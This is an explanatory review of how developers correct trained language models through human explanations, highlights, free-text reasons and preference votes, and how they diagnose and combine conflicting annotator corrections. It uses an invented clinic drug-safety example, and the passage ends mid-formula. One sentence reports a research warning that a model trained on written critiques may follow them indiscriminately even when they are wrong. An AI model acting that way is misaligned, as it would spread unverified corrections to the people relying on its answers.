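# Correcting a trained language model through explanations when people disagree or the model lacks the knowledge

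## Two open problems in correcting a trained language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it on a very large amount of text. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its predictions. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Trained models still make mistakes. They may have learned a misleading pattern or a fact that is now out of date, or they may write in a way that users dislike. A correction is a person's statement that an output is wrong or should be different, whether or not the person gives a reason.

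People who correct a language model often contradict one another, so its developers have to decide what to train on. Some corrections also contain facts that the model never saw in training and would have to learn. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) lists both as open problems (NLP is natural language processing, the handling of human language by computers). It surveys 15 studies in which people looked at a display of how a model had reached its output and used what they saw to fix the model.

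### How people change a model's behaviour

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. The examples are often preference comparisons, in which an annotator (a person who judges or corrects outputs for training) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such comparisons to score any answer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

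Developers like comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert (2025) observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But a comparison carries little information, because the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Some early projects asked annotators to rate how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, then reduced the rating to a win or loss before training the reward model.

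It is also possible to change what a model does without touching its weights. In-context learning is a model's use of information in its prompt, such as a worked example or a pasted document. The effect is temporary. As *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) puts it, a prompt is gone once the task changes, while improving the model itself normally takes specialists, large computing clusters and a training pipeline. (The paper's own experiment is an exception: a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself, with no training run.)

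An invented case shows where these tools have difficulty. A clinic's assistant, built on a language model, says that drugs A and B are safe together. Five reviewers check the answer, and Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 approve it. Reviewer 4, a pharmacist, objects that a March 2026 guideline withdrew the combination after a trial found kidney damage. Reviewer 5 also objects but gives no reason. The reviewers also disagree about how long the answer should be.

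Pasting the pharmacist's objection into the prompt would probably correct the answer, but only for that conversation. A preference comparison can change the model's weights, but it leaves out the guideline, the trial and the kidney damage. It records only reviewer 4's vote against the answer, which is identical to reviewer 5's.

### Explanations in two directions

Researchers in this field use the word "explanation" for two things. A model explanation is an account, for people to read, of why a model gave its output. It may be a sentence, or the input text with the most influential words shaded. A human explanation is a person's written reason for a correction, such as the pharmacist's remark about the guideline, given to the model or its trainers.

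*Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the roles of model explanations and human explanations. Model explanations help people understand a model and find its faults. For example, an image classifier can do well in testing because it relies on a watermark that happens to accompany one class of picture. People will rarely detect this from accuracy figures alone, but they may from a map of the pixels that affected the prediction. Human explanations help teach the model, and Teso and colleagues judge that a handful of them is often worth many labels without explanations.

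Explanation-based debugging joins the two. People see model explanations, give feedback in response, and the feedback goes into fixing the model.

### Explain, collect feedback, update

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe the work as a loop with three steps. The system shows people an explanation of the model, the people respond to it, and the developers (or a program they wrote) use the response to update the model. The loop can run once or many times. In their survey, a "bug" is any contamination in the learning or prediction that leads to wrong outputs or teaches the model an association that causes errors.

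Ribeiro and colleagues ran the loop in 2016 on a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups by topic. The messages contain many accidental patterns. Some punctuation marks, for instance, appear more often in one group because of how its members write, and a classifier can learn to rely on the punctuation instead of the subject. The researchers hired workers online and showed them ten predictions, each with a score for how much every word had counted. The workers marked the words that should not have counted. The researchers deleted those words from the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the exercise. The classifier did better on a new kind of text after each of three rounds.

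The feedback people can give depends heavily on what they see. They can accept or reject words if the display shows words, or check the labels on influential training examples if it shows those. It also matters who gives the feedback. The survey gives the example of a model that classifies medical records. Its developers seldom know enough medicine to judge it, so they have to ask doctors.

The survey sorts updates into three kinds, the most direct of which is for people to adjust the weights themselves. Teso and colleagues' model case is EluciDebug, a 2015 program that sorted email with a simple statistical classifier. The classifier kept a readable weight for every word, and users raised or lowered those weights on a chart. This method is fast because it doesn't require retraining, but the size of the adjustments can be rather arbitrary. A 2020 study raised a word's weight by 20% for the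 category that the word supported and cut it by 20% for the opposite one, and according to the survey, nobody knows whether 20% is the best figure. A more serious problem is that people need to understand what a weight means before they can adjust it sensibly. A large language model has billions of weights, and none is labelled with a concept such as "kidney damage" that a pharmacist could look for.

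Developers can instead change the training data and retrain the model. They can correct wrong labels, delete misleading words, or write extra examples that contradict a false pattern. This works on any model because it doesn't require inspecting the model's internals.

The remaining option is to change the training process. Developers can add a penalty that grows as the model's word scores move further from the ones people marked, or switch off internal features people judged irrelevant and retrain the model using the remaining features. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that tested which technique suits which task or type of model.

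### The two questions of 2021

Most of the 15 studies were about classifying English text. Only two used pretrained language models, the predecessors of today's systems. The faults were often ones a developer could easily have removed by stripping out punctuation or names before training. The survey's section on harder bugs raises the question of what happens when the feedback itself is difficult.

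Different people may respond differently to the same explanation, which raises the question "how can we integrate their feedback to get robust signals for model update?" The survey credits this question to Ghai and colleagues, whose *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) studied a setup in which the model picks the examples whose labels would help it most and shows its reasoning to the person labeling them. The study found that explanations invite richer feedback than labels alone, but can also anchor people's judgement and add to their mental workload. The survey also raises the related question of what to do when feedback conflicts with the training examples.

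It advises relying on collective feedback rather than on individuals, because any one person's feedback may be incomplete or mistaken. That is sensible if the mistakes are slips that others will not repeat. In the clinic, however, this advice would count against the only reviewer who has given a reason. Disagreements also have such different causes that no single rule is likely to work for all of them.

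The other question, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni raise, is how human feedback could inject new knowledge into a model, especially one whose workings people cannot read. This is harder than confirming or removing something the model has learned, and the new knowledge "may not even be apparent in the explanations". A model explanation shows what influenced an output. If the assistant's training text ended before March 2026, the guideline influenced nothing, and even a perfectly faithful explanation would contain no trace of it. A reviewer who only inspects the explanation has no reason to suspect a gap, and the pharmacist noticed it because she already knew the guideline.

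### Why a highlight can remove a cue but not add a fact

Marking words was the most common form of feedback in the studies of text classification. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) describes a built-in limit of this method. For an input text of L words, x = (x₁, …, x_L), a highlight explanation is a list of scores, a = (a₁, …, a_L), where aᵢ is the importance of the word xᵢ. In practice, each score is often 0 or 1. Because a highlight contains only one score per input word, it cannot convey knowledge of the world or causal relationships.

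One slot is enough to remove a cue, because the misleading word is in the text, the model already reacts to it, and a zero in that word's slot identifies exactly what training should suppress. A missing fact has no slot because it isn't in the text. Suppose the clinic's assistant were a simple classifier that labelled questions about drug pairs "safe" or "unsafe". The pharmacist could mark the names A and B as important and change the label to "unsafe", and training on that example might well reverse the answer. But the highlight and new label would leave out the date, the trial and the kidney damage, which a doctor would want to know about when treating a patient who has been taking both drugs since last year.

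A free-text explanation can be any length and can use words that aren't in the input. Hartmann and Sonntag give an example from a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another. One sentence describes a blond child, and the other says that the child has brown hair. The highlights are "blond" and "brown". The annotator's written explanation is that the child would not have brown hair if he or she was blond. Only the written explanation includes the step that matters, which is that one colour rules out the other.

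Experiments at the time showed little advantage for free text, though. Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no work comparing the two types. A 2022 study that did compare them got similar results with both, perhaps because the dataset's instructions had encouraged annotators to reuse the highlighted words in their sentences.

### XMD, a system that learned from clicks

*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) packaged the whole debugging loop as a web application for text classifiers. The application calculates how much each word contributed to a prediction and marks the influential words in the text. The user clicks on a word and chooses "add" or "remove". In an example from the 2023 conference version, a classifier correctly labels a sentence about Muslims as hateful, but the word "muslims" has an importance of 0.75. When the user chooses "remove", the word's target score becomes 0 and the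 other words keep their scores. Choosing "add" sets a word's target score to 1.

The program then retrains the classifier to minimize L = L_task + L_ER. L_task is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels. L_ER is the squared or absolute difference between the model's word scores and the targets. To keep the sum low, the classifier has to get the labels right and stop relying on the words that the user removed.

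Lee and colleagues tested this on a classifier that judges whether a review is positive or negative. They trained it on the SST collection and measured its accuracy on SST and on three collections from other sources.

| Test collection | Accuracy without feedback (%) | With feedback, squared difference (%) | With feedback, absolute difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (training source) | 93.4 | 94.7 | 94.0 |
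| Amazon products | 89.1 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
| Yelp restaurants | 89.0 | 91.8 | 94.4 |
| Movies | 82.0 | 94.5 | 94.0 |

The gain on Movies is 12.5 percentage points, the largest in the paper. (The abstract gives a figure of up to 18%, which does not follow from the published tables.) Results on hate speech were mixed, even though the feedback only removed cues, which is the easy case. The cues were names of groups, such as "black" and "muslims", and they were removed wherever they occurred. With the squared difference, and with the penalty restricted to posts that the model had classified correctly, accuracy rose from 88.2% to 90.1% on HatEval but fell from 64.5% to 62.3% on the Gab Hate Corpus. Restricting the penalty to posts that the model had misclassified reversed both changes, with accuracy falling to 86.3% on HatEval and rising to 67.9% on the Gab corpus.

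In these accuracy tests, the researchers simulated human feedback, using word markings from an existing dataset for the reviews and a fixed list of group names for hate speech. Each source gives only one set of answers, so the results don't show what happens when reviewers disagree. People gave feedback only in a timing test, in which two graduate students worked through 50 texts. They took about 60 seconds per text to correct the model's highlights and about 110 seconds to mark the important words from scratch.

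XMD would have been of little use to the pharmacist. When it explains single texts, it shows only those the model has classified correctly, because clicks on a wrong prediction would reinforce the wrong label. It would therefore never have shown her a false statement that two drugs are safe together.

### What changed when models could read the reason

In 2022, written explanations were harder for a machine to use than clicks. According to Hartmann and Sonntag, the usual method was to use a parser to turn each explanation into a logical rule. Anything that didn't fit into such a rule was lost. The rule was then used to put rough labels on new examples, and the model was trained on those.

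A current language model can accept the pharmacist's sentence as written. The sentence's effect depends on when it arrives, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) organises the field by this timing. A comment in the prompt redirects one attempt without changing the model, while a comment used in training changes the weights and so affects every later conversation.

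*FLEx* (2026) takes the prompt route. Its method groups a model's errors by similarity and selects a few typical ones. Annotators write an explanation for each and revise it until the model answers correctly with the explanation in its prompt. The explanations improved later answers without changing the weights, in models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. However, the method requires someone to already have the right answer, and in the clinic people disagree about what that is.

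*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) gives an example of the training route, in which a model had to find a path through a grid with obstacles. Early in training, at step 156, the model declared one grid impossible. A written critique pointed out that a particular move down was allowed, and the model found the path on its second attempt. By step 616 it was reasoning better on its first attempt, before receiving any critique. Training without written feedback had got stuck, with the model answering "infeasible" for every grid. But a model can practise reading grids, and the prompt contains every rule it needs, whereas practice won't produce the contents of a guideline. Tayal and colleagues similarly argue that when an error comes from a gap in a model's knowledge, the model can't identify what is missing by criticising its own work. A person or a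 document has to supply the missing knowledge, which then has to get from the prompt into the weights. One method is self-distillation, which trains the model to behave without the extra text as it does with it.

Language models can read people's reasons, but it is still unsettled whose reasons should count. The edition of Lambert's book dated 29 November 2026 still lists as an open question whether to treat disagreement between annotators as noise or as a signal. Tayal and colleagues warn of a newer hazard. A model trained to act on written critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, even when they are wrong. If the pharmacist had misremembered the guideline, her sentence could have changed the assistant's answer just as easily.

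## Collecting corrections with reasons and finding out why they conflict

The clinic's developers can't tell from a three-to-two vote whether the pharmacist is mistaken, unusually cautious or better informed than her colleagues. To find out, they need more information from the reviewers, and each extra piece takes time to collect.

### Five forms of correction

The pharmacist could express the same objection in five forms.

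| Form | What the pharmacist would give | What the developers learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Wrong" | Whether she accepts the answer | Which part is wrong, and why |
| Preference | A choice of another answer over this one | Which of the two she thinks is better | Whether either answer is right |
| Highlighted words | The drug names and "safe together" | Where the problem is | The guideline, the trial and the date |
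| Free-text reason | "A March 2026 guideline withdrew this combination after a trial found kidney damage" | The fact behind her objection, and how to check it | Whether other considerations also moved her |
| Edit of the model's inference | A change to a statement such as "You value caution" | Whether the system has misread her | Anything outside the statements on offer |

Highlighting adds little to the cost of labelling when texts are short. In *ER-Test* (2022), a study of training with highlights, researchers paid online workers $0.25 per text for a label, $0.30 for highlights and $0.35 for both, based on rough estimates of the time needed. Long specialist documents cost far more to highlight. For *ERASER* (2019), a test collection of texts with highlighted evidence, medical professionals took 31 minutes on average to mark up a document, at about $13 per document.

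The person who made a judgement should also be the one who explains it. Older datasets usually gave workers an approved label and asked them to highlight the words that supported it. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), people chose the label themselves and then highlighted their evidence, because explaining someone else's choice is error-prone.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured what people's reasons add to their votes. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers and chose one answer or "neutral", while software logged their clicks. The annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained their thinking aloud. Finally, the researchers gave a language model one to eight of a person's past judgements and asked it to predict that person's verdict on other pairs.

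With the judgements alone, the predictions were right 50.1% of the time for helpfulness and 48.9% for harmlessness, where random guessing would score 33.3%. Adding the spoken reasons raised these figures to 53.7% and 50.5%. Adding the click logs instead gave 49.2% and 45.7%, which is worse than using the judgements alone. The reasons took about five times as long per item to collect as the logs, which is a lot of extra time for a gain of a few percentage points. On average, the system also did no better than always guessing the person's most frequent answer. But the experiment only tested whether reasons help to predict more votes, so it did not measure the value of a reason like the pharmacist's, which contains the guideline that no number of votes would supply.

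Asking people to reflect can also change their corrections. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) tested asking annotators about their relevant lived experience before they judged how harmful something was. The median session grew from 43.8 to 51.4 minutes, and the labels moved towards both ends of the scale, with the largest change at "clearly harmful". Developers who start asking for reflection halfway through a project may therefore see disagreement rise even though the model and the annotators haven't changed.

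### What to record with each correction

A correction is easier to interpret later if the developers store five things with it:

- Who gave it, and in what role. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, advise dataset builders to publish each annotator's own judgements, and to collect background information about the annotators, instead of releasing only a combined label. A history also shows habits that one correction can't. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a program to recognise which of four annotators had written a label and its explanation. It was right 57.3% of the time from one annotation and 96.4% from the average of 50.
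- When the person gave it. A newer guideline may have overtaken the correction, and the date also shows whether someone has changed their mind.
- Its source, with the edition and date. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite a suggestion that evaluations relying on expert opinion, rather than on guidelines with version numbers, may amplify disagreement.
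- The cases it is meant to cover. The pharmacist may object to the combination for everyone, or only for patients with weak kidneys.
- What the person saw, and the exact question. A verdict on one answer alone isn't comparable with a choice between two.

The pharmacist's entry could read, "Reviewer 4, a hospital pharmacist, wrote this on 9 June 2026, citing a guideline from March 2026. The correction covers any patient taking A and B together, but not either drug alone. The reviewer saw one answer and was asked, 'Is this safe to send?'"

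### From choices to named preferences

Free-text reasons are hard to compare because people phrase the same thought differently. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model write a short list of possible reasons in advance. People then made choices and corrected the system's guesses about which reasons had influenced them.

The method addresses a basic problem with preference data: two options usually differ in many ways at once. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, people assume she likes small classes rather than names near the start of the alphabet, but a standard preference model treats both explanations as equally plausible.

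Such a model starts by turning each option a into a list of numbers, φ(a), which has 4,096 entries in this study. It gives the person a weight for each entry, written together as θ, and assumes that the person picks a over a′ with probability

P(a over a′) = σ(θ · (φ(a) − φ(a′))),

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Twenty choices can't pin down 4,096 weights. The researchers therefore reduced the problem to ten weights with names, in five steps:

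1. A program draws pairs of options from the collection, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes reasons for choosing each side of every pair.
3. The language model groups these reasons into themes, and turns the main themes into dimensions with a name and two ends. "Privacy", for example, runs from "Public" to "Private".
4. The language model judges which of two options is higher on a dimension. From many such judgements, the program calculates a score for each option.
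5. For each dimension, the program finds the direction in the 4,096-number space that best predicts the scores. Movement along that direction now has a name.

The list of reasons thus comes entirely from a language model, which may pass its own biases on to the list.

The researchers registered their predictions in advance and ran two experiments. In one, 450 people each made 20 choices between responses to moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people chose between films. A third of the participants only made choices. The program showed everyone else three inferences after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could affirm or remove each inference, and another could move it to any of five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

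The system then looked for the ten weights θ that minimise

−Σₜ log σ((2yₜ − 1) uₜ · θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

Here uₜ is the difference between the two options in choice t on the ten dimensions, and yₜ is 1 if the person took the first option and 0 if not. The sum is large when the weights assign low probability to the person's actual choices. The λ term pulls the weights towards zero, and the μ term pulls them towards θ̄, the profile that the person's edits imply. The constants λ and μ set the strength of each pull. For each dimension, θ̄ is the average of the inferences that the person accepted or adjusted, with removed inferences counted as zero.

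The table gives the change in accuracy when the system predicted choices that it had not used for fitting.

| Version tested | Compared with | Moral dilemmas (percentage points) | Films (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, named dimensions | Choices only, ten random dimensions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Choices plus affirm or remove | Choices only, named dimensions | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Choices plus five levels | Choices only, named dimensions | +2.3 | +2.6 |

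All the gains are statistically significant, but the small loss is not. Much of the benefit came from having a sensible list of reasons, before anyone had edited an inference. Edits helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, and helped less as it saw more. Editing was fairly quick. The median session, including practice and final ratings, took about 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for films.

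In the group with the −0.7 result, people clearly preferred the profile that included their edits, even though it predicted their choices no better. People's approval of a corrected profile is therefore poor evidence that the correction worked. The display may also influence people, since *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that rationales written by language models sway people's ratings of how plausible an answer is. In the five-level version, the system selected a level before the participant responded, which could have a similar effect.

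Wojtowicz and colleagues also built a list of 15 dimensions for chatbot answers, including conciseness, structure and depth, but didn't test it with participants. The list captured 6.2% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. In the clinic, such a list would suit the dispute about length but not the pharmacist's objection. The system might infer from her vote that she values caution, and she could remove that statement, but she would have no way to add the guideline.

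### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines disagreements in two existing datasets, both made up mostly of real users' requests to chatbots. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators compared each pair and noted whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point difference between an annotator's scores for a pair as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

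They selected every pair on which annotators disagreed about the better answer, except those where all the verdicts were ties or slight preferences. This gave 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

The researchers read 100 of the selected pairs from each dataset and drew up ten causes.

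| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task: the request has several valid readings | 20 | 22 |
| Verbosity: how much detail to give | 38 | 44 |
| Format: lists, headings or paragraphs | 20 | 32 |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems and stories | 14 | 22 |
| Complexity: how much expertise to assume | 10 | 10 |
| Safety: whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16 | 0 |
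| Capabilities: whether to say that the task is impossible | 4 | 4 |
| Complying compared with refusing | 5 | 4 |
| One kind of refusal compared with another | 20 | 0 |
| Errors, including invented facts and broken output | 14 | 24 |

The columns add up to about 160% because a disagreement can have several causes. To see whether others would assign the same causes, three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which here gave partial credit when two coders' lists of causes overlapped, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

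Zhang and colleagues attribute over 75% of the disagreements at least partly to individual preferences or unclear requests, so careless annotators can't account for most of them. Ordinary reward models still score one response clearly higher in such cases. The mix of causes also depends on what users ask. Disagreements over which of two refusals is better make up a fifth of the MultiPref cases and none of the HelpSteer2 cases, so the clinic's developers shouldn't assume that either column describes their reviewers.

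The "errors" row refers to mistakes in the chatbot's answer. Annotators may disagree about such an answer because one missed the mistake or because they differ on how much it matters. The dispute over drugs A and B would probably fall in this row. But the row doesn't distinguish a reviewer who read carelessly from one who read carefully but didn't know about the new guideline, and the two need different treatment.

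### Sorting conflicts into five causes

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, sort disagreements about safety by the response they need. Mistakes in carrying out the task need better training and quality control, ambiguous instructions need rewriting, and differences in values need deliberation about how to accommodate them. The five-way sorting below adds differences in taste, from Zhang and colleagues, and differences in knowledge, to cover the clinic example. None of the sources proposes or tests all five categories together.

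| Cause | Sign in the reasons | Check | If the check confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The reason doesn't support the correction, or it concerns the wrong text | Show the person the correction and ask again | Fix or drop the correction |
| Unclear task | The reasons answer different questions | Supply the missing instruction or context and ask again | Rewrite the task |
| Difference in knowledge | One reason contains a checkable fact that the others lack | Verify the fact, show it to the others and ask again | Keep the fact with its source |
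| Values | People accept the same facts but weigh harms, benefits or duties differently | Ask whether any further fact would change their minds | Decide openly whose standard applies, or preserve both |
| Taste | The reasons concern length, format or style | Ask whether the other version would suit someone else | Let users choose |

It makes sense to compare facts before concluding that people disagree about what is right, because someone who lacks a fact can appear to have different values. If a conflict has several causes, the developers have to go through the checks once for each point in dispute.

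*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) describes a procedure for finding errors that was used for a dataset called VariErr. Four annotators judged whether one sentence in each of about 500 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. In a second round, all four judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. A label whose explanation fails this test is probably a mistake, while two conflicting labels that both pass represent real variation. The procedure takes a lot of work, since 1,933 explanations required 7,732 further judgements. It also wouldn't catch an outdated belief that all the annotators share.

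Errors and unclear instructions can look alike in the data. Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. The task was to judge the chatbot's reply, but some people mistakenly marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Others marked replies as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the instructions didn't make clear whether that was enough.

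Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the verdicts of 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met set criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference (odds ratio 1.01). This supports supplying missing context before debating the medical question. But unclear cases explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better questions would not remove most of it. Differences in how strict or lenient individual physicians were also weren't the main reason, since differences between individuals accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

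Before paying annotators, developers can check for unclear tasks by comparing the answers of several language models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators and found that the models disagreed much more on texts that people also disagreed about. Disagreement among models therefore suggests that the text or the instructions are ambiguous. This check wouldn't help with the guideline, because models trained before March 2026 could all agree that A and B are safe together.

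Difference in knowledge is the least studied cause of conflicting corrections. Borgohain and Mariathas came close to studying it when they tested whether judging cases in one's own specialty affected disagreement among physicians. They found no effect, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, and they describe the test as underpowered.

When people share the task and the facts, their remaining disagreements come from values and taste. These disagreements can be hard to separate from those caused by unclear instructions, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because clarifying a rule often means choosing whose values it will follow. In one of their conversations, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators tended to call this unsafe, while those with at most a high school education tended to call it safe. The labels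 alone don't show whether the groups differed in values, in medical knowledge or in whether they counted tea as medical advice.

The same researchers doubt that developers should ask for reasons, because asking is costly and people often misreport how they decided. They instead infer each annotator's rules from the labels. A program identifies which concepts occur in each conversation, such as "model: changing the subject", and finds combinations that predict when the annotator will say "unsafe". In tests on language models acting as annotators, these simple rules reproduced 71% to 83% of the labels. The method requires no extra work from annotators, but it needs many labels from each person, and the clinic has only one per reviewer. Like highlights, it also can't capture the March 2026 guideline, because the guideline isn't in the text.

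### The clinic's disagreement

The clinic has two conflicts, one about whether the drugs are safe together and one about the answer's length. The developers should separate them, because a reviewer could rightly reject the safety claim and still like the length.

For the safety conflict, they start with reviewer 5, who objected without giving a reason. If he clicked the wrong button, they drop his vote. If he objected because the answer didn't mention alcohol, he and the pharmacist cast the same vote about different problems. If he had read the same guideline as the pharmacist, he supports her, but two people citing one document aren't two independent sources.

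Next, the developers ask reviewers 1, 2 and 3 what question they thought they were answering. Suppose reviewer 1 judged only whether the answer was easy to understand. Then his approval doesn't conflict with the pharmacist's objection, and the task needs rewriting. Reviewers 2 and 3 judged safety, and both relied on a reference book from 2025. The developers confirm that the guideline exists and show it to them. If both now reject the answer, they had disagreed with the pharmacist because of a difference in knowledge.

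Reviewer 3 might instead read the guideline and reply that it concerns long-term use, while the user asked about a single dose. In that case the question lacks context, and the developers should specify the duration and ask again. Or reviewer 3 might agree that there is a risk of kidney damage but think that patients in severe pain should be free to take that risk. This is a conflict of values, so another trial report might not resolve it.

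The dispute about length looks like a matter of taste, and verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both of Zhang and colleagues' datasets. But the dispute could also come from an unclear task, if some reviewers imagined a doctor reading the answer and others imagined a patient. Once the developers specify the reader, any remaining difference is probably taste.

### When people agree for different reasons

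The procedure starts when people disagree, so it would never examine a unanimous verdict, even if people reached it for different reasons. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the explanations in VariErr and a similar dataset, LiveNLI, into eight kinds of reasoning, such as relying on world knowledge or noting that the text doesn't mention something. They then compared four annotators in each dataset. When all four chose the same label, 24% of the pairs of explanations in VariErr and 38% in LiveNLI still used different kinds of reasoning.

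Annotators also gave similar reasons for different labels. One text described an author's "hunches" about management, and annotators had to decide whether it contradicted the claim that the hunches were unrealistic. Two of them gave essentially the same reason, that the text didn't settle the matter, but one chose "neutral" and the other "contradiction". They understood the text similarly, so they probably disagreed about what the labels meant. Developers using the five-way sorting would classify this as an unclear task, but only if they had collected the reasons.

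Overall, people who reasoned alike were more likely to agree on the label than people who agreed on the label were to reason alike. These figures justify asking for reasons on a sample of unanimous answers, though they don't measure hidden conflict directly, because the categories are broad and two different lines of reasoning may both be sound. If all five of the clinic's reviewers had relied on the 2025 book, no one would have disputed the assistant's mistake, but asking for their sources might have exposed it.

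### When there is no stable preference

All five causes apply only when each person has a view to explain, and sometimes people don't have one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers used only the "much better" judgements for a later test, because the "slightly better" ones were too inconsistent. Some disagreement between people would therefore arise even if they all held the same views.

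Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same problem in existing data (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). In a dataset called PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated. In 136 of them, or 19.9%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Of these, 44 involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model, and the researchers classified them by probable cause:

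- In 25 cases (57%), the person seemed to have no real opinion. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
- In 14 cases (32%), the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model can look balanced one day and evasive the next.
- In 4 cases (9%), the person had probably misread or misunderstood something.
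- In 1 case (2%), the person seemed to have a genuine view that had not yet settled.

These are shares of the inconsistent ratings, not of all ratings, and the causes are the researchers' interpretation. Inconsistent ratings can still have a large effect on majority verdicts. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators had rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. The consistent annotators were not necessarily right, since a person who rates nearly everything as very harmful will also look consistent. It is still unknown whether such filtering improves a trained model.

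Before this sorting, developers therefore need to check whether people answer consistently. They can repeat a small share of the questions after a few days, and if people reverse themselves without new information, there may be no conflict to explain. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test while disagreeing with a colleague who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Only their reasons would show that they interpret the word differently.

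The reasons people give can be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then justify their choices. In 200 trials, the justification page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen, and people failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is known as the "morning star" by linking the name to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant defended the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

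People in Wu's study couldn't see both answers while writing, which made the swap hard to spot. Annotation software can keep both on screen. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of people's statements about why they liked an answer, and to rely more on reasons that others can verify. Even if the pharmacist were wrong about what first made her suspicious of the assistant's answer, the developers could still look up whether the March 2026 guideline withdrew the combination.

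## Combining conflicting corrections by vote or by reliability

Asking every reviewer for reasons takes time, so developers with thousands of disputed answers usually use a formula that counts votes or gives more weight to the people who seem most reliable. Either way, they assume that combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. Ghafouri and colleagues identify this as an unstated assumption of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

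### Majority vote

Majority vote keeps the label that more than half the annotators chose. In the clinic, three of the five reviewers approved the statement that drugs A and B are safe together, so it enters the training data as correct and the two objections are left out. Developers can keep a little more information by using the share of votes, here 0.6, as the probability that the answer is right.

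Neither version accounts for who voted. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learning From Crowds* that if one expert and several novices label the same item, and the novices all make the same mistake, they outvote the expert. The researchers were building software to find cancer in medical scans. Only a biopsy could confirm the right label, so they had to rely on the opinions of radiologists ranging from leading specialists to beginners.

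### How a narrow vote becomes a near-certain answer

Preference training turns votes into rewards, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Suppose the five reviewers compare the assistant's answer with one that warns against combining the drugs, and split 3 to 2 as before. The model gives each answer a reward r and assumes that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

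P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

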